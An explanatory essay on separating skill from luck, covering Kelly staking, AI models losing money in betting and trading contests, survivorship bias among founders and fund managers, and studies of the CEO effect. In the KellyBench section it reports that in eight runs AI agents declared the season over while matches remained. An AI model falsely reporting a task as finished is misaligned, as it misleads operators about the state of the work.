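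To avoid ruin, an agent with a small edge needs much more capital relative to its stakes than one with a large edge. At 55 per cent accuracy, an agent with ten units loses them all about 13 per cent of the time, and one with 20 units less than 2 per cent of the time. At 51 per cent accuracy, an agent with ten units loses them all 67 per cent of the time, and it would need 100 units to bring the risk below 2 per cent.

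A fatal error can also come long before the money runs out. A bettor who stakes the full Kelly amount has roughly an even chance of seeing its wealth fall to half the starting sum at some point, even though its long-run prospects are excellent. At half the Kelly stake, the chance is about one in eight. If the owner closes the account after such a fall, the bettor can no longer profit from its edge.

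So, at least in theory, how much a gambler bets and whether they avoid going broke can matter more than how often they win. In several experiments in 2025 and 2026, AI models received real or simulated money and chose their own bets.

### KellyBench

Grady and colleagues built KellyBench, which simulates the 2023–24 season of the Premier League, England's top football division. An agent starts with a bankroll, which the study scales to £100,000, and works through about 120 matchdays. It has results going back to 1993, detailed player statistics and the bookmakers' odds, and can write programs to build its own statistical models. After each matchday it receives the latest results and can revise its methods. The agent takes 500 to 1,000 actions over a season.

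The odds include a bookmaker's margin of about 5 per cent. On an event with an even chance, a winning £1 bet earns about 90 pence, so an agent has to be right 52.6 per cent of the time to break even. The 51 per cent bettor in the table above would lose money over time.

Each of five models played the season five times, and all five lost money on average.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Runs that lost everything |
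|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 of 5 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 of 5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 of 5 |

The main reason was that the models had no edge. On the bets they placed, all five gave less accurate probabilities than the bookmakers' odds. An agent without an edge should bet nothing. KellyBench requires a bet on every matchday but accepts bets of a penny, and an agent that bet a penny each time would have beaten every model's average result. One run of GPT-5.4 came close to doing this. It compared its forecasts with the odds, found the forecasts slightly worse, and placed penny bets on 60 per cent of matchdays.

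Without an edge, the size of the agents' bets determined how quickly they lost money. On the opening day, one run of Claude Opus 4.6 estimated a 40 per cent chance that Burnley, a newly promoted team, would beat the champions, Manchester City. The odds implied 12.5 per cent. The full Kelly stake on those figures is 32 per cent of the bankroll. The agent staked a quarter of that, added two smaller bets on the same match, and lost all three, which together made up 13 per cent of its money. An agent that bets wherever its estimate is furthest above the market's will tend to bet on its own worst errors. This one recognised the problem, blended its estimates with the bookmakers' odds much as Benter had done, and finished the season almost level.

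Other agents identified the right approach but didn't follow it. Nearly every model discussed Kelly staking in its reasoning, but in seven of the 25 runs the agent wrote code for it and never used that code to place bets. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for fractional Kelly stakes, then repeatedly garbled its commands and accidentally put 98 per cent of its remaining money on one match. In one run, GLM-5 wrote three critiques of its own performance that correctly blamed its fixed 25 per cent estimate of the chance of a draw, but it didn't change the estimate. In eight runs the agent declared the season over while matches remained.

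The highest hit rate of any run was 62.3 per cent, high enough to look like skill. That agent, also Kimi K2.5, was 70 per cent ahead at its peak, but it abandoned its forecasting method in mid-December and as a result ended with about a ninth of its starting money.

The Dixon–Coles model, a statistical method from 1997 for predicting football scores, lost 15.4 per cent but still did better than three of the five AI models. A person with two years' experience of football modelling, given a week to prepare, made 5.1 per cent on 39 bets. A deep-learning researcher who was new to betting lost 4.3 per cent.

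One season is weak evidence for ranking these bettors. Even if the winning human's probabilities were correct, the strategy had a 38 per cent chance of losing money over those 39 bets. In GPT-5.4's best run, one bet at odds of 9 to 1 earned 35 per cent of the starting bankroll, and the other bets together lost a little. But the models lost money in 22 of 25 runs, and their forecasts were consistently worse than the odds, so it is very unlikely that they had an edge hidden by bad luck.

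### Alpha Arena

In the first season of its Alpha Arena contest, from 18 October to 3 November 2025, the startup Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency contracts without human help. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* says that the models worked from a condensed feed of prices, trading volumes and technical indicators.

Two models made a profit. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances published by Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang: $12,231 for Alibaba's Qwen3 Max, $10,489 for DeepSeek, $5,799 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, $5,445 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, $4,208 for Grok and $4,126 for GPT-5. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* gives the same balances for the two winners but different ones for the losers, including $6,919 for Claude and $3,733 for GPT-5.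 According to ForkLog, the contest's website showed even lower figures. All the accounts agree on which models made money and which lost it.

The models that made money had almost the same hit rate as those that lost it. Protos puts the rate between 25 and 30 per cent for all six models. iWeaver, a software company, reports that Qwen won 30.2 per cent of its 43 trades and DeepSeek 24.4 per cent of its 41. DeepSeek therefore had about ten winning trades and 31 losing ones. To finish ahead, it must have earned more than three times as much on its average winning trade as it lost on its average losing one.

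Trading costs explain part of the difference. Nof1 found that in early runs the models traded too often and took small gains that fees wiped out. During the season, Gemini made 238 trades and paid $1,331 in fees, while Claude made only 38 trades. Low fees did not guarantee a profit, however. Claude lost heavily, and Qwen won despite paying the most in fees, $1,654.

The result also depended on when the contest ended. If it had stopped on 27 October, nine days after it started, four models would have finished in profit. Qwen and DeepSeek had roughly doubled their money by then, and Claude and Grok were briefly in profit too.

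Models did worse in a later round, described in ThinkAdvisor (2026). Eight models traded US technology stocks in four two-week competitions, again with $10,000 each. Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and together the models lost about a third of the money. Grok 4.20 had the best result, with 158 trades, while Qwen made 1,418 trades under the same instructions. Azhang concluded that language models "can't really make money by themselves" and need a system of data and tools around them.

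### The World Cup and the currency markets

Football betting gives a cleaner comparison, because every bettor faces the same matches and prices. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) asked four models to forecast each of the tournament's 104 matches about a day before it began. The models could search the web and stake up to $100 of imaginary money on each match. No model could have learned the results in training, because the matches had not been played. The KellyBench researchers could not rule out that their agents had learned results this way, although they told the agents to follow explicit rules and saw no sign of betting from memory.

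The four models picked the same most likely result in 92 per cent of matches, but their returns ranged from a loss of 18 per cent to a gain of 10 per cent.

| Bettor | Bets | Hit rate | Total staked | Profit or loss | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 104 | 67% | $6,305 | +$650 | +10.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | 51% | $1,471 | +$118 | +8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | 63% | $8,660 | +$322 | +3.7% |
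| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | 33% | $1,519 | −$275 | −18.1% |
| $100 on every favourite | 104 | 68% | $10,400 | +$1,041 | +10.0% |

GPT-5.5 earned more per dollar than Gemini with a much lower hit rate. Claude had the lowest hit rate because it placed 58 per cent of its bets against the market's favourite, on draws and underdogs. The agent in the first table that wins 30 per cent of its bets at 4 to 1 profits because its odds are too generous, but Claude's odds mostly were not. Claude also tended to stake more when it was less confident. Its small stakes, about $21 on average, kept a poor return from becoming a large loss.

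Ding and colleagues attribute the spread in results partly to stake size and partly to whether a model took the market price into account. The choice of bets probably mattered more than stake size, since doubling every stake doesn't change the return per dollar. The researchers also write that every model lost money when it bet against the market, but in their results Grok gained 33 per cent on its five such bets. Five bets are too few to support a conclusion either way.

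None of the models forecast better than the market. The odds had a Brier score of 0.469, and the models scored between 0.471 and 0.483. This score measures the squared distance between forecasts and results, so lower is better. The best model's return was about the same as that of a rule that put $100 on every favourite. Favourites happened to win more often than their odds implied, which may have been luck too. For someone backing favourites at these odds, chance alone typically moves the return over 104 matches by about 7 percentage points in either direction.

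In eight matches all four models were wrong, and each time all four had backed the favourite. An investor who divided money among them would have been betting on nearly the same picks four times, with different stakes.

Jack Jiang's laboratory at the University of Hong Kong's business school tested AI models in live foreign exchange markets. The university reports returns ranging from a gain of 9.9 per cent for Qwen to a loss of 15.1 per cent for DeepSeek, and models that traded more often did not necessarily earn more. DeepSeek had been one of the two winners of Alpha Arena's first season. Qwen came first in both contests, which may reflect skill, but the markets differed and two contests are very few.

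### How little a short season can prove

A bettor who wins 55 per cent of the time at even odds has an excellent edge. Yet over 40 bets, about as many as Qwen and DeepSeek each made in Alpha Arena's first season, that bettor has about a one in five chance of losing more bets than they win. A bettor with no edge has a 44 per cent chance of winning more than they lose. A contest of that length will therefore often rank the worse bettor higher.

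With enough contestants, somebody nearly always finishes ahead. The blog Flat Circle counted 11 contests in which AI models traded or bet on markets, according to ThinkAdvisor. In every contest, at least one model made money, but the median model did so in only two. Anyone who read only about the winners would conclude that AI models can beat the market. Most professionally managed funds also fail to beat the market.

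Larger trials are under way. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 accounts in which copies of one Qwen model traded their users' own cryptocurrency for 21 days. This is far more data than six accounts provide, but the results were not 3,505 independent tests, because all the agents shared a model, a market and the same three weeks of price movements. The paper also retracts three of its team's earlier findings.

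The contests may understate what AI systems can now do, because KellyBench tested models from early 2026 and forecasting has improved quickly. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs with ten professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. In the summer of 2026 they led by only 0.26, which could easily be due to chance. Matching professional forecasters is different from beating a market price, which already reflects the opinions of many of them.

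Better tools may also help. *AlphaCrafter* (2026) describes a group of cooperating AI agents that performed about as steadily in live trading with imaginary money as in tests on past data, while older machine-learning methods did much worse live. A firm with a profitable system also has good reason to keep it private. Alexander Izydorczyk, formerly head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, said that no AI trading program he follows has shown a lasting edge, but he expects the first successful ones to stay secret for a while.

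An agent with an edge can also grow rich before anyone can tell its skill from luck. Suppose an observer wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a bettor that wins 55 per cent of the time, and accepts a 5 per cent risk of mistaking a coin-tosser for a skilled bettor. The observer needs to see about 620 bets, and by then a skilled bettor using Kelly stakes has typically grown its money about 22-fold. If the bettor wins only 51 per cent of the time, the same test takes about 15,500 bets, by which point its money has also typically grown about 22-fold.

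## Founders and investors: the failures that are not counted

A founder may start only two or three companies in a lifetime, while a trader may place several hundred bets in a year. Two or three results are too few to separate a founder's skill from luck, so people compare founders with one another. But they mostly hear about the founders who did well, which can lead to *survivorship bias*, the error of judging what causes success by looking only at those who succeeded.

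### Ten wins in a row

Suppose 10,000 founders each face a series of rounds, such as finding a first customer, raising money and getting through a recession. A founder who loses a round is out. A thousand are skilled and win each round with probability 0.6, while the other 9,000 are ordinary and win each round with probability 0.5.

| Rounds | Skilled founders still unbeaten | Ordinary founders still unbeaten | Chance that an unbeaten founder is skilled |
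|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| 5 | 78 | 281 | 22% |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 41% |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 81% |

Ten wins in a row raise the chance that a founder is skilled from 10 to 41 per cent. Most unbeaten founders are still ordinary, because there were nine times as many ordinary founders to begin with. Twenty wins in a row would be much stronger evidence of skill, but the chance that anyone in the group would manage it is only about one in 22.

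At least one ordinary founder will almost certainly win all ten rounds, yet each of them has less than one chance in a thousand of doing so. Rich people with poor judgement are therefore evidence that some unreliable agents will rise if enough of them try, but not that a given unreliable agent will probably rise. A skilled founder is six times as likely as an ordinary one to finish unbeaten, but still has only a 0.6 per cent chance.

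The same holds for AI agents if their results are independent. If 9,000 copies with even odds in each round instead made identical decisions in the same market, all 9,000 would have perfect records one time in 1,024, and otherwise none would.

### Failures that drop out of the sample

Looking only at survivors can also make a practice seem profitable when it does nothing for the average company. Suppose 1,000 companies play safe and each earns 5 per cent a year. Another 1,000 take a large risk, and half of them earn 30 per cent while the other half lose 20 per cent, so their average is also 5 per cent. If the losers close and disappear from the records, the remaining risk-takers all show earnings of 30 per cent. Anyone who studied only existing companies would conclude that taking the risk multiplies profits by six.

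Jerker Denrell, who studies decision-making in organisations, calls this the undersampling of failure. In an article by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004), he adds that people misjudge even the failures they know about. They call a decision visionary if it worked and reckless if it didn't, although the behaviour was much the same and chance influenced both results.

Denrell also argues that a spectacular success can be a sign of bad judgement. Suppose inflation jumps one year in 20. Cautious forecasters never predict a jump, so they are right 95 per cent of the time. Bold forecasters predict a jump in three years out of ten, roughly at random, and are right 68 per cent of the time. In a year when inflation jumps, everyone who predicted it belongs to the less accurate group.

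Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* reports that Denrell and Christina Fang found this pattern in three years of quarterly forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal*. Forecasters who had made a successful bold prediction were the worst over the long term. One of them, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation when most others did not, and said a visit to a busy jeans manufacturer had given him the idea. In the two previous periods he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

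Denrell extends the argument to founders. A founder with one success among many failures may receive a fortune to try again in another industry. The comparison with forecasters is imperfect, though, because a founder who is usually wrong may still have an edge.

### How often start-ups succeed

Roughly half of new businesses in the United States close within five years, though some close because their owners retire or sell rather than because they fail. Venture capital funds buy shares in a small, carefully chosen group of young firms that they hope will grow rapidly, but most of these firms don't achieve the result their investors want.

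Their value is also concentrated in very few of them. Daniel and Todd report in *How much does performance differ between people?* that the top 0.5 per cent of companies funded by Y Combinator, an American start-up investor, account for more than two thirds of the total market value. An investor who picked 20 of these companies at random would have about a 10 per cent chance of including one from the top 0.5 per cent, and one who picked 200 would have a 63 per cent chance. Such an investor can be wrong about nearly every company and still do well, provided the portfolio is large enough and the early shares were cheap.

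If founders succeeded only by luck, those who had succeeded once would do no better the next time. Lerner (2010), in *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital*, summarises a study he did on this with Paul Gompers, Anna Kovner and David Scharfstein. They counted a venture as a success if it went public (sold shares on a stock exchange).

| Founder's history | Chance that the next venture succeeds |
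|---|---|
| Succeeded before | 30% |
| First venture | 18% |
| Failed before | 20% |

Past success therefore has some predictive value, but seven in ten of the founders who had succeeded before did not succeed the next time. Having failed before did no visible harm to a founder's chances. If founders differed only in fixed skill and all of them tried again, about 15 per cent of those who had failed should have succeeded, because that group would include more of the less able founders. Their actual rate of 20 per cent suggests that founders learned from failing, or that investors gave a second chance mainly to the better ones. Survivorship bias may affect these figures too, since they leave out anyone who failed and could not raise money again.

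Founders' higher success rate after a first success need not come from skill alone. In *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship*, Gompers, Kovner and colleagues (2009) found that successful founders were persistently good at choosing the right industry and time. They also suggest that suppliers and customers are more willing to commit resources to a founder they believe is skilled, which makes the next success more likely. This belief would also help a founder whose first success was luck.

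### Skill and luck among fund managers

Fund managers are easier to study than founders because they report returns every month and researchers can include funds that closed. Their skill is usually measured by *alpha*, the amount by which their average return exceeds that of a comparable portfolio that tracks the market, although estimates of alpha always include some luck.

Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, worked out how good the best records would look if the funds differed only in luck. They took the monthly returns of 3,156 American share funds from 1984 to 2006 and adjusted them so that every fund had a true alpha of zero. In returns after fees, an alpha of zero means the manager has just enough skill to cover the fund's costs. They then drew months at random, the same months for every fund, and re-estimated each fund's alpha.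 Any fund that now seemed to beat the market had done so by luck. They repeated this 10,000 times and compared the results with the real ones.

The table gives alpha divided by its standard error, which prevents funds with short or erratic histories from dominating the extremes.

| Position among the funds | Luck alone | Real funds after fees | Real funds before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | −1.32 | −2.34 | −1.72 |
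| Median | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 90th percentile | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.59 |
| 97th percentile | 1.94 | 1.91 | 2.44 |
| 99th percentile | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

Funds around the 90th percentile beat their benchmarks by more than 3.3 per cent a year after fees, for as long as they were in the sample. In about nine out of ten simulations, luck alone produced a better result at the same percentile, though the managers of the real funds must have looked highly skilled. About 30 per cent of the funds had a positive estimated alpha after fees, and Fama and French conclude that most of these were "just lucky". Real funds matched the simulations only in about the top 3 per cent, and nobody could tell the skilled managers there from the lucky bad ones. Before fees, the real results were more spread out than luck alone would produce, which suggests that some managers have skill and others do worse than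 chance.

*False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (Barras, Scaillet and Wermers, 2010) estimates how many funds are skilled. It illustrates the method with a population in which 2 per cent of funds have a positive alpha after fees, 75 per cent have an alpha of zero and 23 per cent have a negative one. A standard test at the 10 per cent significance level will pick out 91 per cent of the skilled funds, or 1.8 per cent of all funds. It will also pick out 5 per cent of the zero-alpha funds by luck, or 3.75 per cent of all funds. Two thirds of the apparently skilled funds are therefore false discoveries.

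To correct for this, a researcher needs to know the share of zero-alpha funds. Barras and colleagues estimated it from the funds' p-values, which measure how surprising each record would be if alpha were zero. The p-values of zero-alpha funds spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those of skilled and unskilled funds bunch near 0, so the researchers could estimate the number of zero-alpha funds by counting high p-values. Among 2,076 funds that existed at some time between 1975 and 2006, they estimated that 75.4 per cent had zero alpha after fees, 24.0 per cent were unskilled and 0.6 per cent were skilled. The estimated skilled share was 9.6 per cent before fees.

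The false-discovery method and the Fama–French test may both underestimate how many funds are skilled. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, found in simulations that the false-discovery method wrongly assigned zero alpha to 65 per cent of the funds whose true alpha was 2 per cent above or below zero. In a reply with the same main title, Scaillet, Barras and Wermers (2019) found a much smaller error using other reasonable assumptions and data up to 2018. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, showed that the Fama–French test has trouble detecting skilled funds because it handles short histories badly. They also found that a rival test, which had reported many skilled managers, detects skill even where there is none. Their own estimate of skill lies between those of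 the two tests.

Some of the disagreement comes from the definition of skill. *Skill, Scale, and Value Creation in the Mutual Fund Industry* (Barras, Gagliardini and Scaillet) models a fund's alpha before fees as *a* − *bq*, where *q* is the fund's size, *a* is the alpha on its first dollar and *b* is the rate at which growth reduces alpha. In their data, *a* averaged 3 per cent a year and was positive for 83.1 per cent of funds, but 62.9 per cent of funds had a negative alpha after fees. The total gain from trading, *aq* − *bq*², is largest when *q* = *a*/2*b*. At that size, growth has used up half of the original alpha, and fees can easily use up the rest.

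So clients may not benefit from a manager's skill. Unskilled managers can also control a great deal of money for years. Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010) found that unskilled funds did badly for long periods, which gave investors time to notice. Many investors stayed anyway, perhaps because they did not realise how much they were paying or had no better choice in their pension plan.

### The "Talent vs Luck" simulation

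The distribution of wealth is far more unequal than the distribution of any ability that people know how to measure. Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda (2018), in *Talent vs Luck*, built a simulation to show how luck could produce the difference. It has these rules:

1. A thousand agents stand at random, fixed points on a square grid. Each starts with 10 units of capital.
2. Each agent has a fixed talent between 0 and 1. Talent follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so about two thirds of agents are between 0.5 and 0.7.
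3. Five hundred events, half of them lucky and half unlucky, wander around the grid at random.
4. When a lucky event comes close to an agent, the agent's capital doubles with a probability equal to its talent. Otherwise nothing happens.
5. When an unlucky event comes close, the agent's capital halves, whatever its talent.
6. Each step represents six months, and the simulation ends after 80 steps, or 40 years.

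In a typical run, the 20 richest agents finished with 44 per cent of all capital. The richest had 2,560 units and a talent of 0.61, almost exactly average. The most talented agent, at 0.89, finished with 0.625 units. Over 100 runs, the largest fortune was 40,960 units, also held by an agent of average talent.

Talent still helped in these results. The most talented agents finished with 63 units on average, compared with 33 for agents of average talent. Pluchino and colleagues also recorded the talent of the richest agent in each of 10,000 runs. The winners' talents formed a bell curve with a mean of 0.667. The curve falls at higher talents mainly because very talented agents are rare, though the researchers take the fall as proof that luck matters more than talent at the top. Dividing the winners' curve by the talent curve for the whole population shows that an agent with a talent of 0.8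 was about three times as likely to finish first as one with a talent of 0.6. Pluchino and colleagues also acknowledge that a talented individual has better odds, but that an average agent usually wins because there are so many of them.

Several of the assumptions increase the role of luck. Talent does not prevent bad events or bring more good ones, and agents cannot move towards opportunities. Agents also differ little in talent, and one with a talent of 0.7 seizes only a sixth more of its chances than one with 0.6. In the typical run, agents averaged 1.35 lucky and 1.66 unlucky events in 40 years, which is too few for luck to even out.

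For an agent of average talent, each event in the simulation raises average capital by 5 per cent but lowers typical capital, because bad luck always halves it and good luck doubles it only 60 per cent of the time. As with gamblers who bet too much, a few very lucky agents account for the high average. Agents also cannot go bankrupt. The poorest agent in the typical run ended with 0.0006 units and could still have doubled them at the next lucky event. The simulation therefore shows that luck can produce great fortunes among people of similar ability when gains compound and nobody can go bankrupt, but not how much of any real fortune came from luck.

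### Cumulative advantage and the music experiment

*Cumulative advantage* is the process by which early success, whatever its cause, makes later success more likely. A founder who has sold one company finds it easier to raise money for the next, and a fund with a good year attracts new clients. This process is hard to observe in real careers because a person who succeeds twice may simply be good at the job.

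An experiment can separate the two explanations by running the same process several times from the same starting point. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, set up a website where 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the songs, while the others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each one. The researchers divided this second group at random into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

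The songs were the same in every world and participants were assigned to worlds at random, so quality could not explain why a song did well in one world and badly in another. When participants could see what others had chosen, the gap between popular and unpopular songs widened, and it became harder to predict which songs would succeed. Both effects grew when the researchers made the counts more prominent. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

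In a later experiment with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts inverted the download counts so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered. A false reputation can therefore make a mediocre product popular, though not always more popular than an excellent one. The songs were free, and an investor with millions at stake will presumably check more carefully before following others.

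If popularity attracts more popularity, the most successful may even be less able than those just below them. *A normative theory of luck* describes a model by Denrell and Chengwei Liu in which exceptional success tends to occur in unusual circumstances, where early luck compounds so strongly that it outweighs merit. A steady business in an ordinary market could never grow so large, however able its owner. Denrell and Liu show in *The Outcome-Quality Dip* that, for a similar reason, a higher market share can indicate lower quality when buyers care about popularity.

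Evidence from academic publishing, by contrast, suggests that quality matters at the very top. An editorial, *Decision making and problem solving in organizations*, reports that Liu and Tsay compared papers' citations with academics' judgements of their worth. The two differed most for moderately successful papers. Well-connected authors could win early attention for a weak paper, but its quality limited its eventual success, and the most cited papers had needed both quality and an early start. This suggests that an agent with poor judgement could more easily reach a good position than the best one.

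### Who pays for a failure

Founders can afford to fail often because other people bear much of the loss. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares, but the company's creditors normally cannot take their houses or savings. Outside funding reduces the founder's share of the loss further, because most of the money lost belonged to investors.

Suppose a founder puts £50,000 into a company, investors put in £1 million, and each side gets half the shares. The company has a 10 per cent chance of becoming worth £8 million and will otherwise be worth nothing. On average it is worth £800,000, less than the £1.05 million put into it. But the founder's half is worth £400,000 on average, eight times what the founder paid. The investors lose £600,000 on average, and would agree to the deal only if they believed the chance of success was at least 25 per cent. A founder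 in this position gains more from persuading investors than from being right about the project.

Outside money also lets founders try again. Lerner reports a success rate of 18 per cent for a first venture and 20 per cent after a failure. If the 20 per cent rate held for every later attempt, a founder who could raise money three times would have a 48 per cent chance of taking at least one company public. Founders can still lose their own money, because banks often require the owners of small firms to guarantee loans personally, and limited liability does not protect a founder who commits fraud.

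Investors protect themselves similarly, by spreading their money over many companies. They can lose at most what they put into each company, while a single success can return a hundred times that amount. Spreading their money protects them less when the failures share a cause, such as a crash that closes the stock market to new companies for several years.

An AI agent that trades or runs a business with its operator's money is in much the same position as the founder. Someone else bears its losses, and it can continue as long as that person is willing to pay. For example, Nof1 paid for more trading competitions even though most of the models in its first one lost money.

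## Chief executives: how much of their success is their own

A chief executive, like a founder, takes risks with other people's money, but usually takes over a company that already has products, customers and staff. If profits then rise, the executive may have made good decisions, or the company might have done well under anyone. A mediocre chief executive can stay for years without doing visible harm if chief executives hardly affect results. If they affect results a great deal, either the job demands good judgement or companies tolerate a lot of bad judgement.

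### Splitting up company performance

Researchers have tried to measure the executive's contribution since the 1970s. They usually start from return on assets, which is a year's profit as a percentage of what the company owns, and treat each company's result in each year as a sum:

result = average + year + industry + company + chief executive + remainder.

The year term captures booms and recessions, the industry term captures the fact that drug makers tend to earn more than airlines, and the company term captures lasting strengths such as a famous brand. In the most common method, researchers add the terms in that order and record how much of the variance in results each one explains. They add the chief executive last, so chief executives get credit only for differences between people who ran the same company.

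The "CEO effect" is the share of the variance in company performance attributed to the chief executive. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, put the most common estimate at about 15 per cent. Quigley and Hambrick (2015), in *Has the "CEO Effect" Increased in Recent Decades?*, found that the share had grown. They estimated it separately for each 20-year period between 1950 and 2009, using the return on assets of 1,015 American companies.

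| Source of variance | 1950–1969 | 1970–1989 | 1990–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 5.4% | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Industry | 16.1% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Company | 47.9% | 34.7% | 31.8% |
| Chief executive | 7.8% | 10.8% | 15.7% |
| Unexplained | 22.9% | 46.4% | 46.7% |

They suggest that Americans came to pay more attention to chief executives partly because chief executives really had become more important. But the unexplained share also doubled, and the method may attribute to executives some unexplained variation that happened to fall within their tenures.

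### How chance gets into the estimate

If chief executives made no difference and every result were random, each executive's average would still differ from the company's average, because a few good and bad years rarely cancel out exactly. If executives serve *n* years each and the data cover *T* years of each company, the method will on average attribute about 1/*n* − 1/*T* of the variance to them. With 20 years of data, that is 15 per cent for five-year tenures and 5 per cent for ten-year tenures. Quigley and Hambrick observed each executive for an average of between five and six years.

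Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, made this objection with a simulation. He kept the record of who ran which company and when, but replaced the companies' results with random numbers. The CEO effect was 17.7 per cent in the real data and averaged 13.3 per cent in the random data. After subtracting the second figure and allowing for sampling error, he concluded that only about 4 to 5 per cent could clearly be distinguished from chance.

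Quigley and Graffin repeated the test and attributed 18.0 per cent of the variance to chief executives in the real data and 11.0 per cent in the random data. The formula also gives 11 per cent, since their sample had about 5.6 years of data per executive and 14.5 per company. But they objected to subtracting the second figure from the first. A standard correction for the number of categories in a model (adjusted R²) reduced the effect to zero in the random data but only to 13.0 per cent in the real data. The random data are all noise, whereas year, industry, company and executive together account for roughly half of the variance in the real data. Noise therefore adds about half as much to the real estimate, so Fitza subtracted too much.

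Quigley and Graffin also used a multilevel model, which estimates how widely executives' effects vary and gives less weight to averages based on a few erratic years. With this model, they found a CEO effect of 21.8 per cent in the real data and 0.1 per cent in the random data.

Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the effect is almost indistinguishable from luck whichever method researchers use. His first simulation drew each year's number independently of the others, but real luck often lasts. A company may profit for years from a product that a previous chief executive developed, and a successor who arrives as those profits begin will look much like a good executive. Averaging several years of results removes less of the luck when it lasts. If the correlation between one year's luck and the next is 0.5, a five-year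 average has 45 per cent of the variance of a single year, compared with 20 per cent if each year's luck is independent.

The disagreement is about this lasting luck. Quigley and Graffin accept that their model does not remove it, and give the example of Mary Barra, who became head of General Motors and inherited a recall of faulty ignition switches. They expect such events to cancel out over many executives, since luck can make an excellent executive look ordinary or an ordinary one look excellent. But the CEO effect measures how widely executives' records vary, not how well they do on average, and luck that is unrelated to ability adds to that variation even if it cancels out in the average.

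### Tests that allow for lasting luck

Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, use a method that accounts for luck that persists from year to year. They calculate how much of the variation in a company's results its executives' tenures explain, then repeat the calculation with the executives in a shuffled order, keeping the length of each tenure. If three people ran a company for four, seven and two years, a shuffled history might put the two-year tenure first. The company's results stay in their original order, so a run of lucky years can coincide with an invented tenure as easily as with a real one. If executives matter, the real tenures should explain the results better than most of the shuffled ones.

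At American companies, chief executives' real tenures mostly did not explain more of the variation in outcomes than shuffled tenures did. For return on assets, real tenures explained 13.6 per cent of the variation, and shuffled tenures explained 14.7 per cent on average. Of nine outcomes, only the amount of cash a company held passed the usual test of significance, and nine independent tests would produce at least one such result 37 per cent of the time even if executives had no effect. The same method found clear effects for sports coaches, so it can detect differences between leaders. Berry and Fowler point out that companies may be good at choosing and motivating executives, so that most perform about equally well.

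Other recent studies fall between the extremes. *The CEO effect and performance variation over time* (Rönkkö, Maheshwaree and Schmidt, 2023) added lasting luck to the multilevel model and rejected both the very large estimates and the claim that nearly all of the effect is chance. *CEOs and Firm Performance* (Koren, Orban and colleagues, 2025) used records of every Hungarian firm from 1992 to 2022 to compare real changes of chief executive with invented changes at firms with stable leadership. A better replacement raised performance by 3 per cent, and a worse one lowered it by 2 per cent.

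A harder test is whether knowing who runs a company helps to predict results that were not used to fit the model. *Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens* (Shimao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to 1,779 chief executives, using close to 100 models, and found a negligible gain. *Contextualized CEO Effect* reports a gain of 3.5 percentage points in the share of variance predicted when a neural network is also given descriptions of the executives' backgrounds and their companies, which is still far below 15 per cent. The older estimates almost certainly include a good deal of luck, but the newer ones do not reduce the effect to zero.

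### Illness and sudden death

All of these methods rely on patterns in the records of executives whom companies chose. An illness is closer to an experiment, because it removes the executive for reasons unrelated to the business. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, matched hospital records with the accounts of 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012. When a chief executive spent ten days in hospital, operating profitability fell by half a percentage point, or 5.8 per cent of its average level. Investment also fell, and financial distress became more likely.

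People stay away from work for much longer than they stay in hospital, which may explain how a ten-day stay could have such a large effect. Danish employees who spent four to six days in hospital missed 39 days of work that year, compared with seven for those who did not go to hospital.

Trouble at the firm might also have made the executive ill. To check, Bennedsen and colleagues looked only at conditions that doctors do not link to stress, and separately at the deadliest diseases, for which nobody would delay treatment until business was quiet. The results were similar. The effect was about half as large when another senior manager fell ill, and it was large in family firms and firms without a board. Most of the firms were small or medium-sized, according to INSEAD (2020), and a multinational could probably manage more easily without its chief executive for a few weeks.

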